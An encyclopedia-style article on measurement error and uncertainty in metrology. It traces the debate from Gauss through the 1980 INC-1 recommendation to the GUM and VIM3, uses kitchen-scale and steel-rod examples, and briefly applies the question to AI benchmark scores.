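# Measurement error when no true value is accessible: from metrology to AI benchmark scores

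## What it means to call a measurement wrong

Measurement error is the amount by which a measurement result differs from the value it ought to have. The concept belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which brings together eight international organizations, sets most of the field's official terms. It maintains the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), first published in 1993, and the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), whose third edition, the VIM3, dates from 2008. Philosophers of science also study measurement error because, for most quantities, nobody can look up the value that the result ought to have.

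A cook puts a bag of flour on a kitchen scale, the display reads 505 g, and someone says the scale reads 5 g too high. This could mean 5 g above the 500 g on the packet's label, 5 g above what a more expensive scale shows for the same bag, or 5 g above what the flour actually weighs. Packers do not fill every bag to the exact gram, and the expensive scale may itself be inaccurate, so only a comparison with the flour's actual mass seems to settle whether the cook's scale is wrong. The cook has no direct way to make that comparison.

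### From the display to a claim about the flour

Before comparing anything, the cook has to decide what the scale is supposed to measure. Metrologists call this the measurand, which entry 2.3 of the JCGM's VIM3 defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The quantity that acts on the instrument can differ from the intended one. In one of the JCGM's examples, an engineer wants to know the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod on the bench is at 23 °C and has a different length, so the engineer has to apply a correction. Similarly, the cook wants the mass of the flour, but the scale carries both the flour and the paper. If the paper weighs 5 g, the scale is working perfectly and the surplus comes from a mismatch between the measurand and the load. From here on, we assume that the cook has allowed for the paper and the surplus remains.

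The 505 on the display is an indication, the final state of the instrument after the weighing. An indication can also be the position of a pointer, and under the JCGM's entry 4.1, *indication*, it need not be a value of the same kind of quantity as the one being measured. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2013) distinguishes indications from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object. "The flour has a mass of 500 g, give or take 2 g" is an outcome. Getting from an indication to an outcome takes inference. An electronic scale responds to the force with which the flour presses down, and its circuits convert that force into grams using assumptions about gravity, the sensor and the levelness of the counter. Under different assumptions, the same indication supports a different outcome. A cook who knows that the scale reads 5 g too high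 subtracts 5 g and reports 500 g, and that report may be good even though the display still shows 505.

The JCGM defines *measurement error* (entry 2.16) as the measured value minus a reference value. A reference value is any value that people accept as the basis of comparison. It can be the true value, meaning the value the measurand actually has, if it has one.

Repeated weighings show that an error can have two parts. Suppose the flour really has a mass of 500 g and five weighings give 504, 507, 505, 503 and 506 g. Write *x* for a single reading, *τ* for the true value and *μ* for the average that endless repetition would produce. Then

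*x* − *τ* = (*x* − *μ*) + (*μ* − *τ*).

The five readings average 505 g, which is also *μ* in this example. The reading of 504 g has an error of +4 g, the sum of a random error of −1 g and a systematic error of +5 g. The JCGM defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging over many weighings shrinks the random part towards zero but does not change the systematic part. Someone who says "the scale reads 5 g too high" normally means the systematic part. The JCGM has a separate term for this, instrumental bias, which it defines as the average of repeated indications minus a reference value.

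The cook can estimate only one of the two parts from the display alone. The readings give a fair estimate of *μ* and of the scatter around it, but no information about *τ*. The same five readings would have come up if the flour had a mass of 503 g and the scale added 2 g, or if the flour had a mass of 505 g and the scale added nothing. Every candidate true value fits the readings exactly if the systematic error is chosen to match, so a thousand more weighings on the same scale would not help the cook choose between them.

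Measurement uncertainty is different from error. An error is a single signed number, such as +5 g. Uncertainty describes the width of the range of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the readings and whatever else they know about the scale. The error can be small even when the uncertainty is large, as when a scale that nobody has checked happens to be accurate to within a gram.

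People find systematic errors by calibrating the instrument, which the JCGM describes as a two-step operation. First, the cook puts borrowed brass weights of 200, 500 and 1,000 g on the scale and notes indications of 205, 505 and 1,005 g. This establishes how the indications relate to the values of the standards. Second, the cook uses that relation to get a result from an indication, by subtracting 5 g from whatever the display shows.

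A cook who checks a kitchen scale against brass weights and finds that it reads 5 g too high knows the scale's error in one sense of the word. A note in the JCGM's entry on error distinguishes two senses. The error is known if the reference is a measurement standard of negligible uncertainty or a value fixed by convention, and unknown if the reference is the true value of the measurand. An annotation from 2014 adds that the concept can be used in either sense, but not in both at once. "5 g too high" is therefore a sound report of how far the scale disagrees with the brass weights, but whether it also reports how far the reading is from the true value depends on the weights.

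### Why a better scale only moves the question

A measurement is in error to the extent that its outcome departs from the true value, so establishing the error requires knowing the true value. The only way to learn the true value of a mass, for example, is to measure it. But that second measurement may also be in error, and establishing its error would again require knowing the true value. It seems to follow that nobody can establish the error of any measurement.

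Metrologists accept that true values are inaccessible. In the Error Approach, as described in the JCGM's entry 2.11, *true quantity value*, the true value is "unique and, in practice, unknowable". According to an annotation to the entry, true values can't be known because the measurement model (the idealized description that links indications to values) may be incorrect and because whoever takes the measurement may make a mistake.

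The natural way to check the kitchen scale is to weigh the same flour on a better one. A laboratory balance shows 500.02 g, and everyone agrees that the kitchen scale is at fault. The balance is better presumably because its errors are smaller, which somebody established by loading it with weights of known mass. Those masses are known because another laboratory compared the weights with better ones. Any measurement presupposes a calibrated measuring system under the JCGM's entry 2.1, *measurement*, so each step up the chain relies on an earlier calibration, and the standards at each step have their own uncertainties.

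For mass, the chain used to end in a metal cylinder near Paris, the international prototype of the kilogram. The cylinder had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, and would still have had that mass if it had lost some of its metal. In 2019 metrologists replaced this definition with one that fixes the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹. The new definition doesn't provide an object to weigh things against, so laboratories have to build apparatus that satisfies it approximately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, this task relies heavily on theory. The apparatus can also be in error, depending on how closely it satisfies the definition.

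The chain never reaches a known true value because nobody can know the state of the flour independently of measuring it. The metrologist Luca Mari, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, contrasts measurement with a telephone line. An engineer can find out how badly the line distorts speech by recording what the caller said directly and comparing it with what came out at the other end.

Agreement among instruments can substitute for that missing original only if we assume that the instruments do not share a bias. If ten scales all show 500 g, the flour probably has a mass of about 500 g. But all ten may be biased in the same way, perhaps because one manufacturer adjusted them with the same faulty weight, and averaging their readings would not remove that error. Theory alone cannot settle whether the readings are right either, because theory and measurement depend on each other. Tal describes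 this circularity for mass. Scientists test a theory of mass by measuring masses, and they judge whether the measurements are reliable by using what the theory implies about mass, force and motion.

The quantity being measured may also lack the single true value that the argument requires. Flour absorbs moisture from the air, and "the mass of the flour" does not specify how dry the flour should be. A more detailed specification narrows the range of masses that fit it, but any finite specification leaves some range, which metrologists call definitional uncertainty. The philosopher Paul Teller goes further and concludes that the quantities physicists habitually measure have no definite values from which a result could differ. His example is "the velocity of sound in air", a phrase that presupposes air of uniform composition, temperature and pressure. No real air is uniform in these ways, and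 removing every such idealization would take an infinite amount of detail.

The remaining uncertainty in the cook's brass weights is far too small to affect a cake. The problem becomes serious at the top of the calibration chain, where no better standard exists, and in fields that have never had such a chain.

### Letting the procedure define the quantity

One way out is to let the measuring procedure define the quantity, as the old kilogram did for a single object. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, worked at pressures too high for any existing gauge, so he had to ask what a figure for pressure could mean when no instrument could supply one. He answered in 1927, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, if weighing on the kitchen scale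 defines the mass of flour, then the flour has a mass of 505 g and the scale does not read too high. The regress stops because there is no further fact for the result to get wrong. As the philosopher Donald Gillies observed, it also becomes pointless to ask whether the method is valid. The laboratory balance then measures a different quantity from the kitchen scale, rather than the same one more accurately, just as Bridgman held that rulers and light signals strictly give two concepts of length. Yet people improve instruments all the time, and realists, who think that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them, argue that trying to reduce error makes no sense otherwise. Carl Hempel added that scientists often have to revise the operations attached to a concept as their theories develop, which a strict operationalist could describe only as switching to a different concept.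 Bridgman himself allowed one name for two procedures whose results agree "within experimental error", but if procedures cannot err, that phrase is hard to interpret unless it refers only to scatter. In 1938 he conceded that his equation of meanings with operations went too far when taken out of context.

### The same question about a test score

A benchmark for artificial intelligence is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a system's score is usually the share it gets right. Suppose a system answers 430 of 500 mathematics questions correctly. The 430 is an indication, like the 505 on the display; Tal counts marks on a multiple-choice questionnaire among the typical indications. People who consult the score usually want to know the system's capability in mathematics, which nobody can observe except through what the system does on this test or another. Someone may suspect that the score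 is too high because the system met some of the questions during training. That suspicion makes sense only if there is some value the score should have had. The cook could borrow brass weights to check the scale, but no laboratory has a system of certified mathematical ability with which to check the benchmark.

Psychologists met this problem long ago in testing people. In 1923, four years before Bridgman's book, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting point, to hold until further observation allowed a wider definition. As a final definition, it would make 430 out of 500 correct by definition and the worry about familiar questions meaningless. Later test theorists instead treat a score as evidence about an underlying ability, using a statistical model that relates the chance of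 a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a good fit between the model and the answers does not determine what the test is measuring.

Those who reject the operationalist escape have three main answers to the problem, and each gives the cook's complaint a different meaning. The first is that the flour has a true mass and the scale's reading differs from it by a definite amount, even though nobody can know that amount exactly. The second replaces error with uncertainty. The cook asks which masses are reasonable given the evidence, rather than how far 505 g is from the truth, and so needs no access to the true value. The JCGM has tried to accommodate more than one view. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, defines error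 in terms of reference values in general, with true values as a specific case. The third answer locates error in the relations among models. Saying that the scale reads 5 g too high then means that the reading, interpreted through a model that ignores the offset, does not cohere with what other instruments and background theory imply about the flour.

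## Error as distance from a true value, from Gauss to 1984

The oldest of these answers is that the scale misses a true mass by a definite amount. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Pierre-Simon Laplace built the theory of errors on this idea in the early nineteenth century. In their tradition, a quantity's true value is the value that a perfect measurement would give, according to *Can we dispense with the notion of 'true value' in metrology?* (Grégis, 2015). Gauss wanted to find the most plausible value of a quantity from observations that disagreed. He opened his treatise on least squares by dividing errors of observation into random and systematic ones.

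### Three parts of a reading

In the classical model, each reading is the sum of the true value, a constant bias and a random part:

*x*ᵢ = *τ* + *b* + *e*ᵢ.

The bias *b* is the systematic error and *e*ᵢ is the random error, so the long-run average of the readings, *μ* in the earlier notation, is *τ* + *b*.

Nobody observes any of the three parts separately. *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications* (de Courtenay and Grégis, 2017) explains that physicists introduce them because they assume that an object stays the same while they measure it repeatedly under the same conditions. If the flour has not changed but the readings differ, something else must account for the differences.

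Draughts, vibrations, electrical noise and other small causes affect a weighing, and there are too many to track. Statisticians therefore treat the weighing as a black box and each reading as a random draw from the infinite population of readings that the scale could produce. The standard deviation of that population, *σ*, describes how widely the readings scatter. Probability here means long-run frequency, the share of draws that would produce a given reading.

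The mean of several readings is a better estimate than a single reading because positive and negative random errors partly cancel. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variance of a sum of independent random quantities is the sum of their variances. The sum of *n* independent readings, each with standard deviation *σ*, therefore has a variance of *nσ*². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *σ*²/*n*. The standard deviation of the mean is *σ*/√*n*, so halving the random error takes four times as many readings. The mean also minimizes the total squared distance from the readings, which makes it the simplest case of Gauss's least squares.

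Suppose the flour has a true mass of 500 g, the scale reads 5 g too high, and ten weighings give 503, 507, 505, 508, 504, 506, 502, 507, 505 and 507 g. The mean is 505.4 g and the standard deviation is about 2 g, so the typical random error of the mean is 2/√10, or about 0.6 g. The mean's actual error is +5.4 g, of which 5 g is bias and 0.4 g is random error. A thousand weighings would cut the typical random error to about 0.06 g, but the mean would still be about 5 g too high.

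The cook cannot detect the bias from these data. To find the spread, the cook subtracts the mean from each reading, and *b* cancels because it is part of both. As Colclough (1987) puts it in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, a constant error produces no differences between successive values from which anyone could infer its size or sign.

A confidence interval does not help either. A statistician would calculate a 95% interval of about 504.0 to 506.8 g from the ten readings. De Courtenay and Grégis stress that the 95% is the success rate of the procedure. If the cook repeated the ten weighings many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run average. That average is 505 g, so almost none of the intervals would contain 500 g, the value the cook wants to know.

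Finding a bias takes information from outside the readings. That information can come from theory, from a calibration certificate, or from a second method that gives a different answer, as happened with the speed of light. De Courtenay and Grégis give the example of an end gauge, a metal block used as a standard of length. A technician measures the difference *D* between the block and a reference block of length *L*ₛ, so the block's length is *L* = *L*ₛ + *D*. Averaging many comparisons improves the estimate of *D*, but any error in *L*ₛ passes into the result in full, and the reference block's certificate typically gives only limits between which *L*ₛ lies. If the room is too warm, the technician also has to correct for the metal's expansion, using a coefficient from a table that may be slightly off. Each correction removes most of a bias and leaves a remainder of unknown size and sign.

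### Adding magnitudes or adding squares

These remainders caused a long practical dispute over how to combine them. Suppose a laboratory has corrected a scale for every bias it knows of. It estimates the remaining error at 1 g from the reference weights, 2 g from the bench's tilt and 2 g from the sensor's temperature. Adding the magnitudes gives 5 g. Adding the squares and taking the square root gives √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 g. A customer who needs weighings good to 4 g would reject the scale under the first rule and accept it under the second.

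Random errors can be combined by adding squares because the variances of independent errors add. A remaining error that is the same in every reading has no frequency distribution. Grégis (2022), in *On the meaning of uncertainty of measurement*, puts the difficulty as "no frequency ⇒ no probability". Without a probability distribution, the error has no variance, so the rule does not apply to it.

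Some metrologists concluded that random and systematic errors should be kept separate. Britain's National Physical Laboratory recommended this in a 1973 code of practice, and a laboratory that followed such advice would report a mean, a random uncertainty and a systematic uncertainty. It would still have to decide how to combine several systematic errors. Colclough, who worked at the National Physical Laboratory, argued that consistency requires adding their magnitudes. He reasoned that the systematic errors that remain are constants, that they could all have the same sign, and that nobody can assign probabilities to their possible values. The only defensible limit for their sum is therefore the sum of their individual limits.

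Jörg Müller, a physicist at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, had made the case for squares a decade earlier. Muller (1978), in *Some second thoughts on error statements*, treated a bias as an unknown shift *α* that the experimenter applies to every reading. If *s*_α is the standard deviation that describes the experimenter's doubt about the shift, and *s* is the standard deviation of a single reading, the ordinary law of error propagation gives the variance of the corrected mean:

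*s*_α² + *s*²/*n*.

A cook who subtracts 5 g from every reading, and thinks this correction is uncertain by about 2 g, gets a combined uncertainty of √(2² + 2²/10), or about 2.1 g. More readings shrink the second term but not the first, so the total never falls below 2 g. The formula correctly accounts for the difference between the two kinds of error, even if no one reports them separately.

Muller also attacked the alternative, arguing that a "maximum limit" is hard to define for a physical error and that an experimenter in doubt can always enlarge it. He accepted that adding magnitudes is the only rule that preserves the meaning of a maximum, but wrote that most users had given it up, mainly because the resulting intervals were unrealistically large, "and who could sell such a product". Colclough conceded that limits that are literally the maximum possible are often absurdly large, and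 that choosing plausible ones usually takes some subjective judgment.

The two men agreed that adding squares is valid only for standard deviations, and not in general for limits or confidence intervals. Muller worked out a case with two independent errors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between −*a* and +*a*, so that the 95% limit for each is 0.95*a*. Adding the squares of these limits and taking the square root gives 1.34*a* for the total, while the correct 95% limit is 1.55*a*. A laboratory that combined its limits this way, without first converting them to standard deviations, would understate its uncertainty, in this case by about 13%.

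Muller and Colclough disagreed about whether a fixed bias can have a standard deviation. Muller answered the objection about frequencies by arguing that a probability distribution can exist even if nobody can check it by experiment, and that "subjective" probabilities obey the same basic rules as "objective" ones. He asked experimenters to choose a figure such that the range from minus to plus that figure would cover the true value in about 70% of cases. Colclough replied that the argument from error propagation is circular, because the law is a rule for combining variances and the dispute is about whether a constant has one. He also argued that probabilities an experimenter assigns out of ignorance are not generally realistic, and that a laboratory relying on them may understate its largest possible error.

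Colclough seems right that the law of propagation cannot show that a bias has a variance. But Muller also argued that the line between random and systematic errors is not fixed, quoting a colleague's remark that "some errors are random for one person and systematic for another". A manufacturer who adjusts a brass weight makes a random error, but the cook who buys the weight gets the same fixed error in every weighing. Colclough quoted the same remark as an example of confusion. If a stranger makes one of the 100 throws used to estimate a die's average score, that throw is the same kind of evidence as the rest. Similarly, an error that came from a random process stays random whoever made it, and experimenters may add its square to those of the other errors. This concession leaves in dispute only biases that no random process produced, such as the error in a theoretical correction that rests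 on a wrong assumption.

Muller was less convincing when he argued that statistical estimates are hardly more reliable than educated guesses. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%, so the cook's 2 g could easily be off by half a gram, which is a good reason to be wary of small samples. But that uncertainty falls to 10% with fifty readings, whereas taking more readings does not improve a guess about a bias.

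### From a letter in 1977 to a vocabulary in 1984

The dispute reached the metrology authorities because customers of calibration laboratories wanted a single number they could use, for example, to judge whether an instrument met its specifications. In 1977 Ernest Ambler, the acting director of the US National Bureau of Standards, wrote to the director of the BIPM about it. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, discussed his letter that September. According to the minutes, the CIPM's *Procès-verbaux des séances* (1977), the theory of random errors was well known. Systematic errors could only be estimated, the estimates depended on the experimenter, and there was no generally accepted way to combine them with the random errors. Practice differed from one laboratory to the next.

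Jean Terrien, the bureau's director, warned the committee that many organizations were studying the question and might issue contradictory recommendations. Another member reported that two international standards bodies had long worked on the question but found it impossible to reconcile the specialists. The committee set up a working group under Pierre Giacomo, the bureau's deputy director, and asked the bureau to work out a recommendation with the national laboratories. The bureau began with a questionnaire, with replies due by 15 May 1978. Muller had already written his report but held it back until after that date to avoid influencing the answers.

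In 1980 experts from eleven national laboratories met and agreed on a one-page text, Recommendation INC-1, which *Measurement Uncertainties* (Collé and Karp, 1987) reprints in full. They divided the components of uncertainty into those evaluated by statistical methods (category A) and those evaluated by other means (category B), and advised against the term "systematic uncertainty" because it could mislead. For components in category B, the experimenter should supply quantities that approximate variances, "the existence of which is assumed". The experimenter then combines all the components by the usual rule for variances. Anyone who wants a wider margin may multiply the result by a factor, but must state the factor. Muller had recommended much the same procedure.

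The objection that a fixed bias has no frequency distribution is met only by stipulation, in the phrase about existence. This was a reasonable way to get laboratories to report comparable numbers, but it did not settle what a variance means for a constant quantity.

The CIPM responded with *Expression des incertitudes expérimentales* (1981), a recommendation from its session of 6 to 8 October. *Uncertainty of Measurement Results*, a short history by NIST, says the CIPM approved the experts' text. The wording that Collé and Karp reprint is more cautious, saying that the proposals "might form the basis of an eventual agreement". The CIPM asked the BIPM to try them out in international comparisons and report back after two or three years.

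The official vocabulary still relied on the classical idea in 1984. The first edition of the VIM, published that year, defined uncertainty as an estimated "range of values within which the true value of a measurand lies", in the wording that Grégis quotes. It did so even though the experts of 1980 had told laboratories how to calculate an uncertainty without mentioning true values.

This definition gives "wrong" a clear meaning. If the flour has a mass of 500 g, a cook who reports a range of 504.0 to 506.8 g is wrong, however careful the weighing was and however many other scales agree. Two laboratories whose ranges for the same quantity do not overlap cannot both be right. A better scale is one whose results lie closer to the true value, which is also how most people who buy one think of it.

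The definition is hard to apply without access to the true value. The cook's range should have been wide enough to allow for the 5 g, but nothing in the ten readings shows that it was too narrow. Neither adding magnitudes nor adding squares would have revealed this, because both rules start from a figure that the experimenter supplies for each bias, and the experimenter can't supply one for a bias they haven't thought of.

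## The shift from error to uncertainty, 1993 to 2012

The experts who met in 1980 wrote a page of principles but no detailed instructions for laboratories. The CIPM gave the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) the task of writing a full guide. An ISO working group drafted the GUM, and seven international organizations published it in 1993. The JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) is the same text with minor corrections.

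The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement defined measurement uncertainty as a parameter, attached to a measurement result, that describes "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". When the parameter is a standard deviation, it is called a standard uncertainty. The 1984 vocabulary had defined uncertainty through a range that contains the true value, so a cook whose range missed the flour's mass was wrong. Under the new definition, a cook who reports 500 g with a standard uncertainty of 2 g makes a claim about which masses are reasonable given the evidence. If the flour later turns out to weigh 506 g, the 2 g may still have been a sound evaluation of the uncertainty, given what the cook knew.

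The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) accepts the older definitions of uncertainty as ideals but objects that they focus on "unknowable quantities", namely the error of a result and the true value of the measurand (clause 2.2). It also treats the word "true" as redundant, because a measurand is already a particular quantity and its true value is just its value (clause D.3.5). The GUM describes its own view as operational (clause E.5.1). It defines a result as the value that someone attributes to the measurand, and uncertainty as a measure of the spread of values that they could reasonably attribute to it, without mentioning a true value in either definition.

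The word "operational" recalls Bridgman. In *Measurement uncertainty*, Walter Bich (2021), a former convener of the JCGM's working group on the GUM, examines Bridgman's influence on metrologists. He argues that a misconception of Bridgman's philosophy conflicts with the probability theory that any calculation of uncertainty needs.

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* keeps the word "error" for the signed difference between a result and the value of the measurand, and calls error and uncertainty "completely different concepts".

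### Classifying methods instead of errors

In the 1970s, metrologists disagreed about how to combine random and systematic errors. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* classifies methods of evaluating uncertainty rather than types of error. A Type A evaluation is a statistical analysis of repeated observations, such as calculating the standard deviation of their mean. A Type B evaluation uses any other method, and draws on earlier data, manufacturers' specifications, calibration certificates, handbooks and general experience.

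Much of the GUM's practical advice is about turning such information into a standard deviation. In one example, a certificate for a one-kilogram steel weight gives an uncertainty of 240 µg "at the three standard deviation level", so the standard uncertainty is 80 µg. A handbook may give only limits, such as an expansion coefficient for copper of 16.52 millionths per degree with an error of no more than 0.40. An experimenter who knows nothing else treats every value between the limits as equally probable. The variance of a quantity spread evenly from −*a* to +*a* is *a*²/3, so the standard uncertainty is *a*/√3, or 0.23 millionths per degree for copper. The same reasoning applies to a kitchen scale that displays whole grams. It shows the same number for any load within half a gram of that number, so the display contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.5/√3, or 0.29 g, even if every reading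 is identical.

The drafters agreed with Muller that a component can be random in one measurement and systematic in the next, which makes "random" and "systematic" poor labels for components of uncertainty. The method an experimenter used to evaluate a component stays the same however the result is later used.

A single rule for combining components requires a variance for each of them, including fixed biases that have no frequency distribution. The experts of 1980 had assumed that such variances exist. The GUM justified this assumption by interpreting probability as how strongly someone believes that an event will occur. It illustrated this interpretation with a bet in which a rational bettor chooses between winning a small sum if the event occurs and winning the same sum if it does not. If the bettor has no preference, the degree of belief is 0.5. On this interpretation a constant can have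 a probability distribution, because the distribution describes what somebody knows about the constant.

Colclough's hardest case was a bias that no random process had produced, and clause E.4.4 addresses it. In its example, a procedure relies on a power series whose higher terms are not known exactly, which creates a fixed offset that repeating the procedure can't reveal. According to the clause, anyone who has grounds for thinking that such an offset exists and matters can express those grounds as a distribution, even a simple one. This is a better answer than the one from 1980 because it identifies the distribution that the variance belongs to. But it makes part of every uncertainty statement a report of somebody's beliefs, which is what Colclough had objected to.

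The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement also rejects the idea that a laboratory should exaggerate its uncertainty to be safe. Understating uncertainty leads people to trust a result too much, but overstating it can lead a factory to buy a more expensive instrument than it needs or to scrap good products. A laboratory that uses someone else's result in its own calculation also needs a realistic figure for the uncertainty.

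Bich considers the GUM's treatment of probability inconsistent, because Type A evaluations rest on observed frequencies and Type B evaluations on degrees of belief. He would prefer degrees of belief throughout. The guide's users rejected a 2014 attempt to revise it in that direction.

### The measurement function and the law of propagation

Most measurements involve a calculation. The experimenter estimates several input quantities and works out the measurand from them, using an equation that the GUM writes as

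*y* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_N).

Here *y* is the estimate of the measurand and the *x*'s are the estimates of the inputs. The inputs include the readings, the values of any reference standards, and every correction that could contribute significantly to the uncertainty. The function *f* is the measurement model in mathematical form. If the data show that the model leaves out something important, the experimenter has to add another input.

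A small deviation δ*x*ᵢ in one input changes *y* by that deviation times the slope of *f* with respect to the input, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. The total change is approximately

δ*y* ≈ Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ) δ*x*ᵢ.

Squaring both sides and taking averages turns the squared deviations into variances. If the inputs are independent, the products of different deviations average to zero. This leaves the law of propagation of uncertainty,

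*u*_c²(*y*) = Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)² *u*²(*x*ᵢ),

where *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of an input and *u*_c(*y*) is the combined standard uncertainty of the result. Muller's formula for an uncertain shift is a special case.

Gauss derived the law in the 1820s, long before the GUM, for errors around true values. Bich calls it "little more than a minor corollary" of Gauss's work. Gauss excluded constant errors from the formula and left the observer to find and remove them. He did not consider how much doubt remains after the correction. The GUM accounts for that doubt by treating the correction as one more uncertain input.

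### A steel rod at 26 °C

Suppose a technician wants to know the length of a steel rod at 20 °C. The instrument reads 1000.230 mm, but the rod is at 26 °C, and steel of this kind expands by 11.5 millionths of its length per degree. If *r* is the reading, *α* the expansion coefficient and *t* the temperature, the measurement function is

*L* = *r*[1 − *α*(*t* − 20 °C)].

The correction is 1000.230 × 0.0000115 × 6, or about 0.069 mm, so the rod's length at 20 °C is about 1000.161 mm.

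Each input is uncertain. The technician might get the uncertainty of the reading from the scatter of repeated readings, the uncertainty of the temperature from the thermometer's certificate, and the uncertainty of the coefficient from a handbook. The first would be a Type A evaluation and the others Type B, but all three enter the calculation in the same way.

| Input | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Change in *L* per unit of input | Contribution to uncertainty |
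|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1000.230 mm | 0.010 mm | 1 | 0.010 mm |
| Temperature | 26 °C | 0.5 °C | −0.0115 mm per °C | 0.0058 mm |
| Expansion coefficient | 11.5 millionths per °C | 1 millionth per °C | −0.0060 mm per millionth per °C | 0.0060 mm |

The combined standard uncertainty is √(0.010² + 0.0058² + 0.0060²), or about 0.013 mm. Adding the three magnitudes would have given 0.022 mm. A customer who wants a wider margin can multiply the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor, typically between 2 and 3. With a factor of 2, the interval from 1000.135 to 1000.187 mm has a confidence level of roughly 95% if the distribution is close to normal.

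The slopes show where better information would help. Halving the temperature uncertainty would lower the total only from 0.013 to 0.012 mm. Cooling the rod to 20 °C would remove the coefficient's contribution, because there would be no expansion to correct.

A correction of zero can still be uncertain, as an example in the GUM shows. A laboratory compares a 50 mm end gauge with a standard and assumes that both are at the same temperature, so it makes no correction for a difference. But the temperatures might differ by up to 0.05 °C, and this possibility contributes 16.6 nanometres to a combined uncertainty of 32 nanometres. Only the calibration of the standard contributes more, at 25 nanometres.

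The simple form of the law fails when inputs share a source of error. Suppose the technician measures two such rods with the same thermometer, uses the same coefficient for both, and lays them end to end. If the thermometer reads too high, both lengths come out too short, so the temperature contributions add directly, as do those of the coefficient. Only the two reading errors are independent. The total uncertainty is about 0.022 mm, whereas treating the two lengths as independent would give 0.018 mm. For such cases, the GUM adds terms for correlations to the law. It therefore still covers the old worry that systematic errors might all point in the same direction, but treats it as a question about which inputs are correlated.

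### A sheet with more than one thickness

The rod's measurand includes a temperature because metal expands as it warms. A metre of steel grows by about 0.012 mm per degree. According to the JCGM, the temperature and pressure at which a one-metre bar's length is defined must be specified if the bar is measured to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough.

No specification of a measurand is complete, and the GUM's Annex D illustrates this with a sheet of material. The measurand is the sheet's thickness at a stated temperature. A technician brings the sheet close to that temperature and measures it at one spot with a micrometer. The technician then corrects the reading for the micrometer's calibration, the remaining temperature difference, and the slight compression under the jaws. The result is a good estimate of the thickness at that spot. The thickness at another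 spot would be slightly different, but it would fit the description "the thickness of the sheet" equally well.

Suppose perfect measurements at five spots would give 1.98, 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 mm. One technician could report 1.99 mm and another 2.01 mm without either making an error. The five values have a standard deviation of about 0.016 mm, and a better micrometer would not reduce it. The drafters called this an "intrinsic" uncertainty, and the VIM3's term for it is definitional uncertainty. It is the smallest uncertainty achievable for the measurand as specified. To reduce it, the customer has to ask for something more specific, such as the thickness at the centre of the sheet. Even that description leaves out the humidity, the air pressure and the way the sheet is supported.

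Most of the guide assumes that experimenters will define their measurands well enough to make definitional uncertainty negligible, so that each measurand has what the guide calls an "essentially unique" value. This assumption is reasonable for a rod in a calibration laboratory. It also allows the guide to refer to "the value of the measurand" in the singular while treating a unique true value as only an idealization.

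### Two approaches in the VIM3

By the time the JCGM revised its vocabulary, metrologists were using the same words for different ideas. The introduction to the JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM3, reprinted 2012) describes a change from an "Error Approach" to an "Uncertainty Approach".

In the Error Approach, the aim of measurement is to get as close as possible to a single true value. Random and systematic errors are always distinguishable and need different treatment. There is no rule for combining them, and the experimenter can usually find only an upper limit on the total error. In the Uncertainty Approach, the aim is to assign an interval of reasonable values to the measurand. More information can narrow the interval, but never to a single value, because definitional uncertainty sets a minimum width.

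This account of the Error Approach does not fit everyone who worked with true values. In a passage that Bich quotes, Gauss regarded the distinction between random and systematic errors as partly relative. A misplaced mark on an angle-measuring instrument causes a constant error for someone who measures the same angle repeatedly, but a random one for someone who measures many different angles. In 1978 Muller had a rule for combining the two kinds of error, which he stated in terms of a range that covers the true value.

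The JCGM kept the term "true value" in the VIM3 because it was in common use and because the committee considered the concept important. It defined a true value as any value "consistent with the definition of a quantity", much as the second edition had done in 1993. All five thicknesses of the sheet are true values under this definition. According to the JCGM, a measurand in the Uncertainty Approach has a set of true values that nobody can know. The exception is a fundamental constant, which the committee considers to have a single true value.

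The move from "the" true value to "a" true value struck some readers as odd. Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, remark that several truths about the same subject might seem to violate the principle of non-contradiction. In the case of the sheet, the values do not contradict each other, because each is true of a different spot and the measurand's description does not specify which spot.

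The vocabulary also had to accommodate a third view, held by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which describes the aim of measurement without true values. The IEC concentrates on single readings of calibrated instruments. The result of a measurement is an interval containing the values of all the standards that would have produced the same reading. If a kitchen scale shows 505 for every brass weight between 499.5 and 500.5 g, a bag of flour that also makes it show 505 gets the interval from 499.5 to 500.5 g.

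The JCGM expressed no preference among these views. Charles Ehrlich of NIST set out the reasoning behind a draft of the VIM3 in *Evolution of Philosophy and Description of Measurement (Preliminary Rationale for VIM3)* (2008), where he wrote that building one vocabulary that harmonizes every approach is "difficult, if not impossible".

### Whether the true value has gone

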